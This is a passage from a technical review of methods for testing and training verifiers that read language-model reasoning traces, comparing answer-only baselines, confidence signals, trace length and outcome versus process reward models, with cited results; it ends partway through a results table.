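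That argument is weak, since a judge that sees the letter still has to work out whether it is right. It would be better to search the remaining text for the letter or the wording of the chosen option, and to report results separately for traces with and without a match. If putting the letter back changes hardly any verdicts, that also suggests the answer has leaked, although the steps may already imply it. This leak does no harm if both arms show the answer, as in the paired test.

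**The judge may have no chance to reason before its verdict.** A judge that sees only the answer and must reply at once can't work through the problem, while a judge that sees the trace has a worked solution to read. The difference between their results then includes the benefit of having any working at all. Tu and colleagues told their judges to give a verdict "without any other words", and list this among the limitations of their study.

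In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations with three judge models on 40 answers to MATH-500 problems. The judges that could think had 256 tokens to do so. The table gives the judges' average accuracy.

| The judge sees | Verdict at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| Question, answer and written reasoning | 84.8% | 90.8% |

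The reasoning seems to add 30 points if the judges reply at once, but only 6 if they can think in both arms. The 30-point figure is also inflated because the researchers chose the 40 answers so that immediate answer-only verdicts were wrong on half of them, which nearly guaranteed a score near 50% for those verdicts. In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues compare judges that see only the answer but can think with judges that read the reasoning but reply at once, because these two setups most closely resembled human raters. That comparison may suit their purpose of measuring how useful the reasoning is to people, but it doesn't isolate the gain from reading it.

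The value of letting a judge think before its verdict varies between tasks. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small Qwen 3 models were about 10 points more accurate on RewardBench, a judge benchmark, when they thought first. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges that had to give a verdict without a rationale were generally less consistent, but a few of the best models stayed stable or improved slightly on hard items. The safest design lets the judge think, with the same token limit, both when it sees the model's reasoning and when it doesn't.

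**The prompt is longer.** A trace can change the verdicts just by adding text or new instructions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) gave ten models short and long versions of the same judging instructions. With the long version, the share of the judges' mistakes that were wrong acceptances fell from 81.3% to 52.4%, while their accuracy hardly changed. The extra text was rules and examples, so a long trace may not have the same effect. Switching between low and medium reasoning effort made no difference, perhaps because the judges also had the reference answer.

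This fault shows up as a shift in c with little change in d'. Persuasive reasoning can produce the same pattern, so c and d' alone aren't enough to identify the cause. Using one template for both arms helps, with a reasoning field that contains "none provided" in the answer-only arm. Tu and colleagues used two prompts that differed by a sentence explaining where the reasoning was, a small but avoidable difference.

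**There are too few wrong answers.** The precision of the error-detection rate depends on how many wrong answers the test contains, however many correct ones it contains. If verdicts change as often as in the 1,000-answer example, 30 wrong answers give an interval of about ±17 points, and narrowing it to ±5 takes about 350. Adding wrong answers from harder questions narrows the interval, but these errors may be easier or harder to catch than those that occur in actual use.

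### Control traces

A third and fourth arm can show whether the verifier responds to the content of the trace or only to its presence. Both arms keep the same question and answer but replace the original trace with different text.

| Control trace | What it tests | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Empty filler | The effect of any text that looks like reasoning | Verdicts change as much as with the real trace |
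| Trace from another item | Whether the reasoning has to concern this question | The verifier accepts as many answers as with the real trace |
| Harmless paraphrase | The effect of wording and style | More verdicts change than when the verifier rereads the original |

Cai and colleagues' filler mentions "spatial arrangement" and "key visual elements" but nothing specific to the image, and ends with a statement that a conclusion can be drawn. For the second control, they used a reasoning trace from another question in the same field. A question about which country had the second-lowest income might come with reasoning about the burden of disease in Tajikistan. This keeps the style and vocabulary but gives the verifier a good reason to be suspicious, so it should lead to more rejections. The filler is a better test of the effect of merely having text there. In their experiment, it made judges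 slightly stricter, while plausible explanations made them more lenient.

Cai and colleagues checked their controls by having a separate model estimate the probability that each text supported the proposed answer. The average was 0.489 for the original reasoning, 0.032 for reasoning from another item and 0.002 for the filler. However, human raters found the filler much harder to read than the real explanations (3.2 against about 4.8 on a five-point scale), so the two differ in readability as well as content. Filler of the same length and plain style would be a cleaner control.

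A harmless paraphrase keeps every claim, number and step, including the mistakes. In the solution to the problem about Cindy's books, "4 + 3 = 7" might become "the French and English books weigh 7 pounds together", but the paraphrase must still leave out the other two books. A model that writes paraphrases may repair an error or add a doubt, so someone has to compare the paraphrases with the originals, preferably without knowing which answers are wrong. The verifier should also read the original trace twice. If 4% of its verdicts change between the two readings and 5% change with the paraphrase, the wording has little effect on the verdicts.

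As a further control, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the number of bones in the human body, at the beginning or end of the trace. In other versions, some or all of the statements were false. Every version kept all of the original reasoning, so the additions should not affect a verifier that focuses on the answer.

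## Building the baseline from the answer and its confidence

The strength of the answer-only arm limits how informative a paired test can be. A developer can make that arm quite strong without showing the verifier any of the reasoning, by combining a judge that works on the question itself with a few numbers that the answering model produces as it answers.

### Recalling or solving

A judge that sees only a question and an answer usually has to answer the question itself, by recalling a fact or working out the result. Sometimes it can take a shortcut, such as substituting a proposed root into its equation or rejecting a negative weight, which is wrong whatever the question was.

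Suppose the judge rejects an answer whenever its own is different. Its error rates are then

false-rejection rate = 1 − s₁

error-detection rate = 1 − (1 − s₂) × m

The judge's accuracy is s₁ on the questions that the answering model got right and s₂ on those it got wrong, and m is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With invented values of 0.95 for s₁, 0.30 for s₂ and 0.5 for m, the judge rejects 5% of the correct answers and catches 65% of the wrong ones. That 65% consists of the 30% where the judge gets the question right and another 35% where it gives a different wrong answer from the answering model's.

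Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often one model's wrong answers match. If n sampled answers to a problem are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, the chance that two of them coincide is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

For example, if three of five wrong answers are 13 and two are 15, C is (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4. Althoubi used Qwen3 models, which can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter version had an average C of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. So a reasoning model that checks its own answers by solving the problem again will often repeat its mistake. A judge from another model family probably shares fewer of those mistakes, but this experiment did not test that.

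*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a judge's grading depends on its ability to answer the question. The researchers collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions, most of them about business and finance and the rest about mathematics and reasoning. Three analysts labelled each response, and the researchers dropped the roughly 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges. They could reason before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts.

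The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the analysts beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered wrongly | Questions it answered wrongly, with a human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
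| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Four of the five judges did much worse on questions that they had answered wrongly themselves. The last column shows that when GPT-4o had a correct reference answer, it agreed with the analysts at least as well on the questions it had failed (0.67) as on the others (0.59). The judges' worse results are therefore unlikely to be mainly because responses to hard questions are harder to grade.

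A judge benefits from writing out its own answer first only if that answer is right. In a second test, the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response. With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.14 on those it could not. Reference answers written by a model can be quite unreliable. Of 40 that GPT-4 had written for an older benchmark, 15 were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. A judge that made the same mistake would reject the correct answer.

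The judges in this experiment read whole responses, including any working, so it isn't a pure test of answer-only judging. Even with the working available, the judges still had to know the answer. A judge that sees no working presumably depends even more on its own ability. It may also drift towards the answer it is checking, which is why some developers hide that answer until the judge has produced its own.

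### Where answer confidence comes from

The answering model's confidence is often cheaper than a judge. There are three common ways to get it.

**Answer-token probability** comes from the probabilities that the model assigns while it writes:

1. The model receives the question q and writes its reasoning r.
2. It reaches the place for the final answer, for example the inside of a box in a mathematics solution.
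3. At each token of the answer a, the developer records the probability that the model gave that token, given everything before it.
4. The developer averages these probabilities. If "13" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, the confidence is 0.97.

The result is an estimate of P(a | q, r), the probability of the answer given the question and the reasoning. In the solution about Cindy's books, the model has already written "7 + 6 =" before the answer, so 13 is almost certain to come next. The high probability mostly reflects that 7 plus 6 is 13, and is only weak evidence that 13 pounds is the total weight.

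An answer-only verifier that receives this number gets information from the reasoning without reading it. Comparing it with a verifier that reads the trace therefore measures what the text of the trace adds to the model's own confidence. To get a probability that doesn't depend on the trace, P(a | q), a developer has to run the model again on the question alone and read off the probability of the same answer.

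The probability works well for factual questions with short answers, which need little reasoning. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of 1,000 such questions. Confidence at the first token of the answer predicted correctness better than agreement among repeated samples did in five of the six cases, and about as well in the sixth.

**Agreement** is the share of sampled solutions that end in the same answer, like the 40 out of 100 that ended in 13. Measuring it doesn't require access to probabilities, but ten samples take roughly ten times as much compute as one. Each sample has its own reasoning trace, so agreement also contains information from reasoning, drawn from many traces.

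Comparing repeated answers to see whether they agree fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Althoubi cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen samples per question and measured how much their meanings varied. This measure distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.88 when the samples disagreed, but only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when all fifteen gave the same wrong answer.

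**Stated confidence** is the model's own estimate, usually a number from 0 to 100. A related method, called P(True), asks the model whether its answer is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies, as *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes:

P(True) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

P(True) is in effect a model's immediate verdict on its own answer, and it can be very weak. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models. Gemini's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.51, while its stated confidence reached 0.81.

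None of the three is best everywhere. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared them on 50 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, these differences could be due to chance. On 50 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the researchers could extract a stated confidence for only three, and those values were nearly constant.

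Combining stated confidence with agreement among samples can work much better than using either alone. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged results over three mathematics tasks. At the largest number of samples, the AUROC was 0.81 for stated confidence, 0.79 for agreement, and 0.88 for the two together. This is a strong result for a method that doesn't read the reasoning. A verifier that does read it may beat one of these signals and still not beat the combination.

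### Answer confidence against judges and reward models

*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether answer-token probability could replace a reward model. Its main test, RewardMATH, contains ten solutions to each problem, one correct and nine wrong, generated by 14 models. A method succeeds if it gives the correct solution the highest score, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time.

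| Method | Correct solution ranked first |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole solution, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% |
| Language-model judge, Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% |
| Untrained generative verifier, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% |
| Four process reward models (PRMs) | 14.1–20.3% |
| Answer confidence, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% |
| Best trained reward model listed, InternLM2-7B | 37.3% |
| Answer confidence, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.2% |

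(Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a text, averaged over all its tokens.)

The three methods above the PRMs in the table use the same 7-billion-parameter model as the 27.1% result, so a better model can't explain the advantage over them. But the comparison methods were weak. The judge had to award up to five points for general qualities such as relevance and clarity, and could not separate solutions with the same score. The generative verifier was an ordinary chat model not trained to verify. The PRMs date from 2023 and 2024, and most of them build on models weaker at mathematics. Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's mathematical ability and its score on this test, so much of the advantage over the PRMs may come from the underlying model.

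They also trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on Qwen2.5-7B, using the model's own solutions. The ORM ranked the correct solution first only 6.8% of the time. Both this and the 2.1% for perplexity are worse than guessing. Scores this low suggest that the correct solutions differ from the wrong ones in some way unrelated to correctness, perhaps in style. That difference could also be raising or lowering the other scores.

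Every method in the table had the reasoning trace as input. Qwen2.5-7B did not write the solutions in RewardMATH, so it had to process the question and all of the reasoning before it could assign a probability to the answer. The result shows that for a small model, the probability of the answer can be more useful than an explicit verdict, but it doesn't show that scoring works better without reading the reasoning.

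Answer confidence did less well at choosing among a model's own solutions. Du and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each MATH-500 problem and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Accuracy was 72.2% with answer confidence, 67.4% with the generative verifier and 64.0% with the judge. Majority voting on the same samples reached 78.2%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 79.2%, a gain of five problems out of 500. In another test, single answers from the same model scored 71.2%. If the settings were comparable, choosing the most confident of 16 solutions improved on a single answer by only about one percentage point.

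### Confidence along the whole trace

An average over the answer tokens ignores everything that happened earlier. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use the probabilities at every token of the trace, still without interpreting the words. Their method, DeepConf, defines the confidence at token i from the k most likely candidates for that position:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

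A higher value in this formula means more confidence, because when the model is sure of the next token, the other candidates have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.80. The DeepConf tests described below usually used k = 20.

There are several ways to turn these values into one score for the trace:

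| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Average | Mean over all tokens |
| Lowest group | Average each window of, say, 2,048 consecutive tokens, and take the lowest |
| Bottom 10% | Mean of the lowest tenth of these window averages |
| Tail | Mean over the last 2,048 tokens |

The window scores are meant to catch a local breakdown that an average over the whole trace would hide. Fu and colleagues observed that confidence drops around phrases such as "wait" and "think again". They sampled 512 traces per problem, kept the highest-scoring 10% or 90%, and weighted the remaining votes by confidence.

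With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, keeping the top 10% by tail confidence raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition. The same filter raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025. Each contest has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to about four problems and one problem. On HMMT, however, the filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident mistakes. Weighting votes by the plain average confidence never changed the accuracy of majority voting by more than 0.4 points.

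In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) investigated where to find information that helps predict whether an answer is correct. At each step of a trace, they measured the model's uncertainty about the next token and, separately, about its final answer. They used three measures of uncertainty, including the spread of the probabilities over the whole vocabulary. From each series they took five features: the average at the beginning, middle and end, the slope, and how well a straight line fitted. They then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict from these features whether the answer was correct. The table gives the classifier's AUROC.

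| Model | GSM8K, next token | GSM8K, answer | GSM8K, both | ProntoQA, next token | ProntoQA, answer | ProntoQA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

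On GSM8K's school problems, uncertainty about the next token was the better predictor for all five models, and adding uncertainty about the answer helped little. Features from the first 300 tokens already gave an AUROC of up to 0.80. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, the classifier was close to chance for two of the models, whatever inputs it received. The "answer" columns also depend on the trace, because the model re-estimates the answer's probability after each new piece of reasoning.

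Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, replaced such hand-made features with a small neural network that takes only the last 2,048 confidence values as input. They found that the values near the end of the trace were the most informative. The network distinguished correct from incorrect traces better than tail confidence did, but the final answers hardly improved. With 128 traces per question, it raised the accuracy of majority voting from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. Each test had 300 questions, so these gains amount to about two, one and two more correct answers, respectively. On ReClor, a reading test with deliberately tempting wrong options, the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter model were only modestly better than chance.

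### Is it only the length of the trace?

Models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them, so long traces are more often wrong. Many confidence scores also change with length, and could predict errors for that reason alone. Mallappa (2026) tested this in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, using 8,000 traces, 16 for each of 500 problems, from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Liu and colleagues used.

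The AUROC in this test compares only traces for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't affect it. To control for length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from the scores and from the logarithm of the trace lengths, fitted a straight line to predict the adjusted scores from the adjusted log lengths, and kept the difference between each adjusted score and the line's prediction.

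| Ranking | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest group | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf's lowest group, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

A count of the tokens did as well as the confidence score or better, and after accounting for length, the score was no better than chance. This is partly because a longer trace has more chances to contain a low window, just as the coldest day of a year is usually colder than the coldest day of a month in the same climate. Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't smooth this out because confidence drifts slowly rather than varying randomly from token to token. When Mallappa extended the analysed part of individual MATH-500 traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window fell by 0.74. After shuffling the tokens, which keeps their values but removes the drift, it fell by only 0.15.

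This doesn't refute DeepConf, whose largest gains came from larger models on harder problems. Only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both correct and incorrect answers, and the 95% interval for the score without length runs from 0.37 to 0.61, so the score could still carry a useful signal. A classifier based on how rapidly confidence fluctuates also kept some information after the correction, with an AUROC of 0.60 on GSM8K but only 0.51 on MATH-500. But the test shows that a trace-level confidence score needs a comparison with length, which the experiments by Grünefeld and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues lack.

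*U-Space* (2026) found that correct and incorrect reasoning traces overlap substantially in length, so length is informative on average but not enough to judge a single answer. The researchers also lengthened the reasoning without adding information, while keeping the question and answer fixed. Some confidence scores rose and others fell, but the probability of the first answer token stayed nearly constant.

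The strength of the length signal also varies between tasks. Althoubi reports an AUROC of 0.965 for length on one benchmark, from a model without any reasoning training, and suggests that the format of the answers matters more than how the model was trained. Length is still an easy baseline to include, because companies that hide the raw thinking generally bill for its tokens, so a developer can use the count without seeing the text.

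### When the model is confidently wrong

Majority voting relies on the most frequent answer being correct. If a model gives the correct answer to a question 25% of the time and one particular wrong answer 55% of the time, a vote of 64 samples is almost never right, which is worse than taking a single sample.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers expected accuracy on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. With 64 samples per question, it did so on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting raised accuracy a great deal on a few questions.

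High agreement among a model's samples was a poor guide to when voting was safe. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most frequent answer was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was correct 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when its samples agreed least. These are small models without reasoning training, and Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Stronger models will get far more of these questions right, but they will still find other questions hard.

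Bahuguna then examined the token probabilities. Averaging uncertainty over the whole response was almost useless, because the answer was one token out of about 600 and the average mostly reflected the surrounding prose. At the answer token, the model was nearly always certain, apparently because the reasoning had already determined the answer. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen option was typically hundreds of millions of times as likely as the next best.

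The answer-token probabilities still distinguished easier questions from harder ones. Over all samples, 82.0% of the correct answers and 76.2% of the incorrect ones passed a fixed confidence threshold, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Among samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (−5.0 to 2.2). A developer could therefore use answer confidence to help decide which questions to send to a person, but it would not help them choose between conflicting answers to one question. RewardMATH also compares solutions to the same problem, and answer confidence did better there, possibly because the scoring model was scoring other models' reasoning and could assign their conclusions a low probability.

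Turning reasoning on can even reverse how confidence relates to correctness. Althoubi found that with Qwen3-8B, a higher answer-token probability went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain majority voting after a correction for multiple comparisons, and weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. However, Althoubi used only 8 samples per question, while DeepConf applied its selective filters to 512.

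### The baseline to beat

If the verifier's job is to withhold doubtful answers, the baseline should combine the available signals into one probability. Logistic regression is enough:

log-odds(correct) = b₀ + b₁v + b₂p + b₃g + b₄ log L

Here v is the score of an answer-only judge that may reason before its verdict, p is the answer-token probability, g is the share of samples that agree, and L is the number of tokens in the trace. The developer fits the weights on labelled questions outside the test set. Because weights can be negative, this also handles signals that reverse, but the developer has to refit the weights for each answering model and reasoning mode. The weights may not carry over to other tasks. Althoubi's learned combination of six signals gained nothing outside the mathematics problems he had fitted it on.

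The developer then adds the trace-reading verifier's score to the formula, refits it, and checks whether the AUROC on the test questions rises. Adding the signals in stages shows which one produced a gain.

| Baseline | Extra requirement | What a gain over it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only judge that thinks first | None | The trace helps more than solving the problem again |
| The same, plus answer probability and agreement | Token probabilities and repeated samples | The trace contains more than the model's confidence in its answer |
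| The same, plus trace length | A token count | The verifier does more than penalise long traces |
| The same, plus confidence along the trace | Probabilities for every token | The content of the reasoning matters, beyond the model's hesitation |

Most developers who can sample an answer several times can carry out the first three stages, even if they have to use stated confidence instead of the answer-token probability. The fourth stage usually requires an open model.

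A verifier that reads traces to choose among several answers to one question has to beat majority voting on the same samples. Beating a single answer or another best-of-N method isn't enough. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, choosing the most confident of 16 solutions worked better than choosing with either the judge or the generative verifier, but it was still six points worse than majority voting. The verifier and the vote should also use the same amount of computation. If reading 16 traces takes as much computation as sampling 10 more answers, the vote should include 26 answers.

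## Training a verifier that reads the reasoning

A developer training a trace-reading verifier chooses whether to label the final answer or each step, and whether the verifier gives only a score or writes out a check before its verdict. Lee and colleagues compared the four resulting designs.

### Four designs

All four take the question and the whole reasoning trace as input.

| Design | Training label | Loss | Score |
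|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier ORM | Is the final answer correct? | Cross-entropy on one probability | That probability |
| Classifier PRM | Is this step correct? | Cross-entropy averaged over the steps | Usually the lowest step probability, or the product |
| Generative ORM | A written check whose verdict matches the answer label | Next-token prediction on the check | Probability of a final "Yes", averaged over several checks |
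| Generative PRM | A written check whose verdicts match the step labels | Next-token prediction on the check | Probability of a final "Yes", averaged over several checks |

The classifier version of an outcome reward model (ORM) outputs the probability p that the answer is correct. If the label y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss on one trace is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

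In the problem about Cindy's books, the solution ending in 13 has a y of 0, so the loss is 2.30 if p is 0.9 but only 0.11 if p is 0.1.

Cobbe and colleagues compared an ORM that predicts once, at the end of the solution, with one that predicts after every token, with the solution's label as the target each time. The single-prediction ORM soon overfitted. The per-token ORM learned more slowly but ended up better, perhaps because it had to judge the reasoning throughout and could not just memorise correct answers. Lightman and colleagues also trained their ORM to predict after every token.

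The classifier version of a process reward model (PRM) outputs a probability for each step, and its loss averages the same formula over the steps. Developers usually leave out everything after the first wrong step, assuming the later steps are wrong too.

A generative ORM needs examples of written checks, which developers get from another model:

1. A general language model reads the question and the trace, writes a check, and ends with "Yes" or "No".
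2. The developer keeps the check only if this verdict matches the known label.
3. The verifier learns to reproduce the kept checks token by token.
4. In use, the verifier writes several checks of a new trace. The score is the average of p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)) at the end of each check.

Step 2 doesn't guarantee that the check is sound, since a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. To get better checks, *Generative Verifiers* (2024) also gave a reference solution to the model that wrote the checks. The verifier did not see that solution in training.

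A generative process reward model (PRM) judges the reasoning step by step, stops at the first step it considers wrong, and then gives a final "Yes" or "No". Developers keep a check for training only if all its step verdicts match the labels.

Lee and colleagues trained all four designs on fixed examples, without reinforcement learning. *ReSI-Math* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a judge that reads a problem and a trace and receives a reward of 1 when its verdict matches a hidden answer label, so the training doesn't need example checks. The judge does seem to need extended reasoning, though. When *CoVerRL* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier without it, the verifier's responses shrank from over 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 training steps, and it was less accurate than the version that could reason.

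*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains a model to estimate the probability of a reasoning trace given the question and the answer. The verifier's score is the logarithm of that probability, divided by the length of the trace.

### Where step labels come from

Answer labels only require a reference answer to match against. Step labels are more expensive, and there are three common ways to get them.

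Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 human labels, which covered only about 12,000 problems. Labelling long traces in law or medicine would cost even more per trace because it requires specialists.

**Sampled continuations** let a developer score steps without human annotators. The developer cuts the trace after a step, has a model finish the solution several times, and counts how many attempts reach the reference answer. For Cindy's books, to use invented numbers, 6 of 8 continuations might reach 17 after "4 + 3 = 7", but only 1 of 8 after "7 + 6 = 13". Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that PRMs trained this way measure whether a step could still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. The two can differ because a strong model may recover from a false step, while a weak model may make a mistake later even if the step was correct.

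**Another language model** can label the steps directly. For the multi-domain data that Lee and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 70B received the question, the correct answer and the trace, and identified the first bad step. It was also instructed to label a step as bad if it was off-topic or hard to verify, so a step labeled bad isn't necessarily false.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested whether a labelling model still needs the correct answer if it checks each solution many times. They took 8,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote determined whether each step was labelled correct. For each solution, they then picked one check that agreed with the majority on every step, and they trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on these checks.

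The test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which human experts marked the first error, if any. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on error-free ones, so it is low if either accuracy is low. The table compares the scores of a PRM that gives only verdicts and one that explains each verdict first.

| How the labelling model checked the training solutions | Verdicts only | With explanations |
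|---|---|---|
| Once | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| With the correct answer shown | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 times, majority vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 times, majority vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The researchers labelled 788 steps by hand, without seeing the synthetic labels. The step-by-step vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check matched on 76%. The labelling model doesn't have to be larger than the PRM. Voting raised the score from 61.8 to 65.1 when a 14-billion-parameter model did the labelling.

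Rahman and colleagues attribute the lower scores when the correct answer is shown to an anchoring effect, in which the labelling model accepts flawed steps if the final answer is right and rejects sound ones if it is wrong. This fits the experiment in which Yeadon and colleagues gave monitors false reference answers. But in the table, showing the correct answer still scored 2.5 and 3.4 points higher than a single check without it. The voting methods used 16 checks, while the method with the correct answer seems to have used only one. A fairer test would take 16 votes with the answer shown. The results show that extra checking can replace a reference answer, but not that the reference answer makes labels worse.

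The PRM that explains its verdicts worked better as a training reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% when trained with the verdict-only PRM and 43.9% when rewarded for matching the reference answer. The advantage over answer matching was one problem on each of the two AIME contests among these benchmarks.

### Combining step scores in long traces

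A PRM has to turn its step scores into one score for the trace, and this gets harder as the trace gets longer. If the PRM wrongly flags a correct step with probability α, and its errors are independent, it rejects a fully correct trace of T steps with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᵀ

If a process reward model (PRM) wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 18% of fully correct 10-step traces and 64% of fully correct 50-step traces. To keep the rate at 5% for 50-step traces, the PRM could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 1,000.

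Errors on neighbouring steps are probably related, which would make the problem less severe. The developer can lower the cut-off for long traces, but the PRM will then miss more real errors. Multiplying the step scores also gives long traces lower scores, since 50 steps scored at 0.98 each have a product of only 0.36. The average doesn't fall with length, but one bad step among 50 hardly changes it. A score that falls with length can also predict errors without detecting any, like the confidence scores that Mallappa tested.

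Lee and colleagues compared four ways of combining the scores of a classifier PRM. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the PRM chose one of 16 solutions to each question, averaged here over five answering models.

| Combination | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 65.4% |
| Product | 65.2% |
| Last step only | 64.5% |
| Average | 64.1% |

They call the differences marginal, although for the weakest answering model the minimum beat the average by 2.5 points.

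They also prove a result about length. For a PRM that multiplies its step scores, the expected squared error of the logarithm of the score is at least

(σ² − 2kρ) T

Here σ² is the average variance of the error on a step, k is the number of neighbouring steps whose errors can be related, and ρ limits how much those errors can cancel out. If σ² is larger than 2kρ, this lower bound grows with the number of steps. The paper's upper bound for an ORM doesn't depend on length.

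The contrast is weaker than it sounds. The proof assumes that the variance of the ORM's error has a limit that doesn't depend on length, so it can't show that ORMs work well on long traces. It also assumes that a trace with a correct answer has no wrong steps. The proof covers the product of the step scores, but the main experiments used the minimum.

### The comparison across 14 subjects

Lee and colleagues began with mathematics, training all four designs on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. The underlying models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The classifier PRM did better than the classifier ORM overall, as in earlier work. With the smaller model, the classifier ORM did worse than majority voting. The generative versions did better than the classifiers, and the generative ORM was slightly better than the generative PRM at choosing among solutions.

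Because human step labels were available in this part of the study, the researchers trained the ORMs on whether every step in a trace was correct, rather than on whether the final answer was correct. The mathematics result therefore compares one label per trace with one label per step, and both kinds of label describe the reasoning.

For the other subjects, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question and 14 subject areas, from law to engineering. The training set had 5,750 questions and about 84,000 traces by Llama 3.1 8B, and the test set had 2,063 questions. All four designs in the main comparison started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and were trained on the same pool of traces. The researchers averaged the results of five training runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each verifier chose among 16 solutions.

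| Answering model | Majority vote | Classifier ORM | Classifier PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
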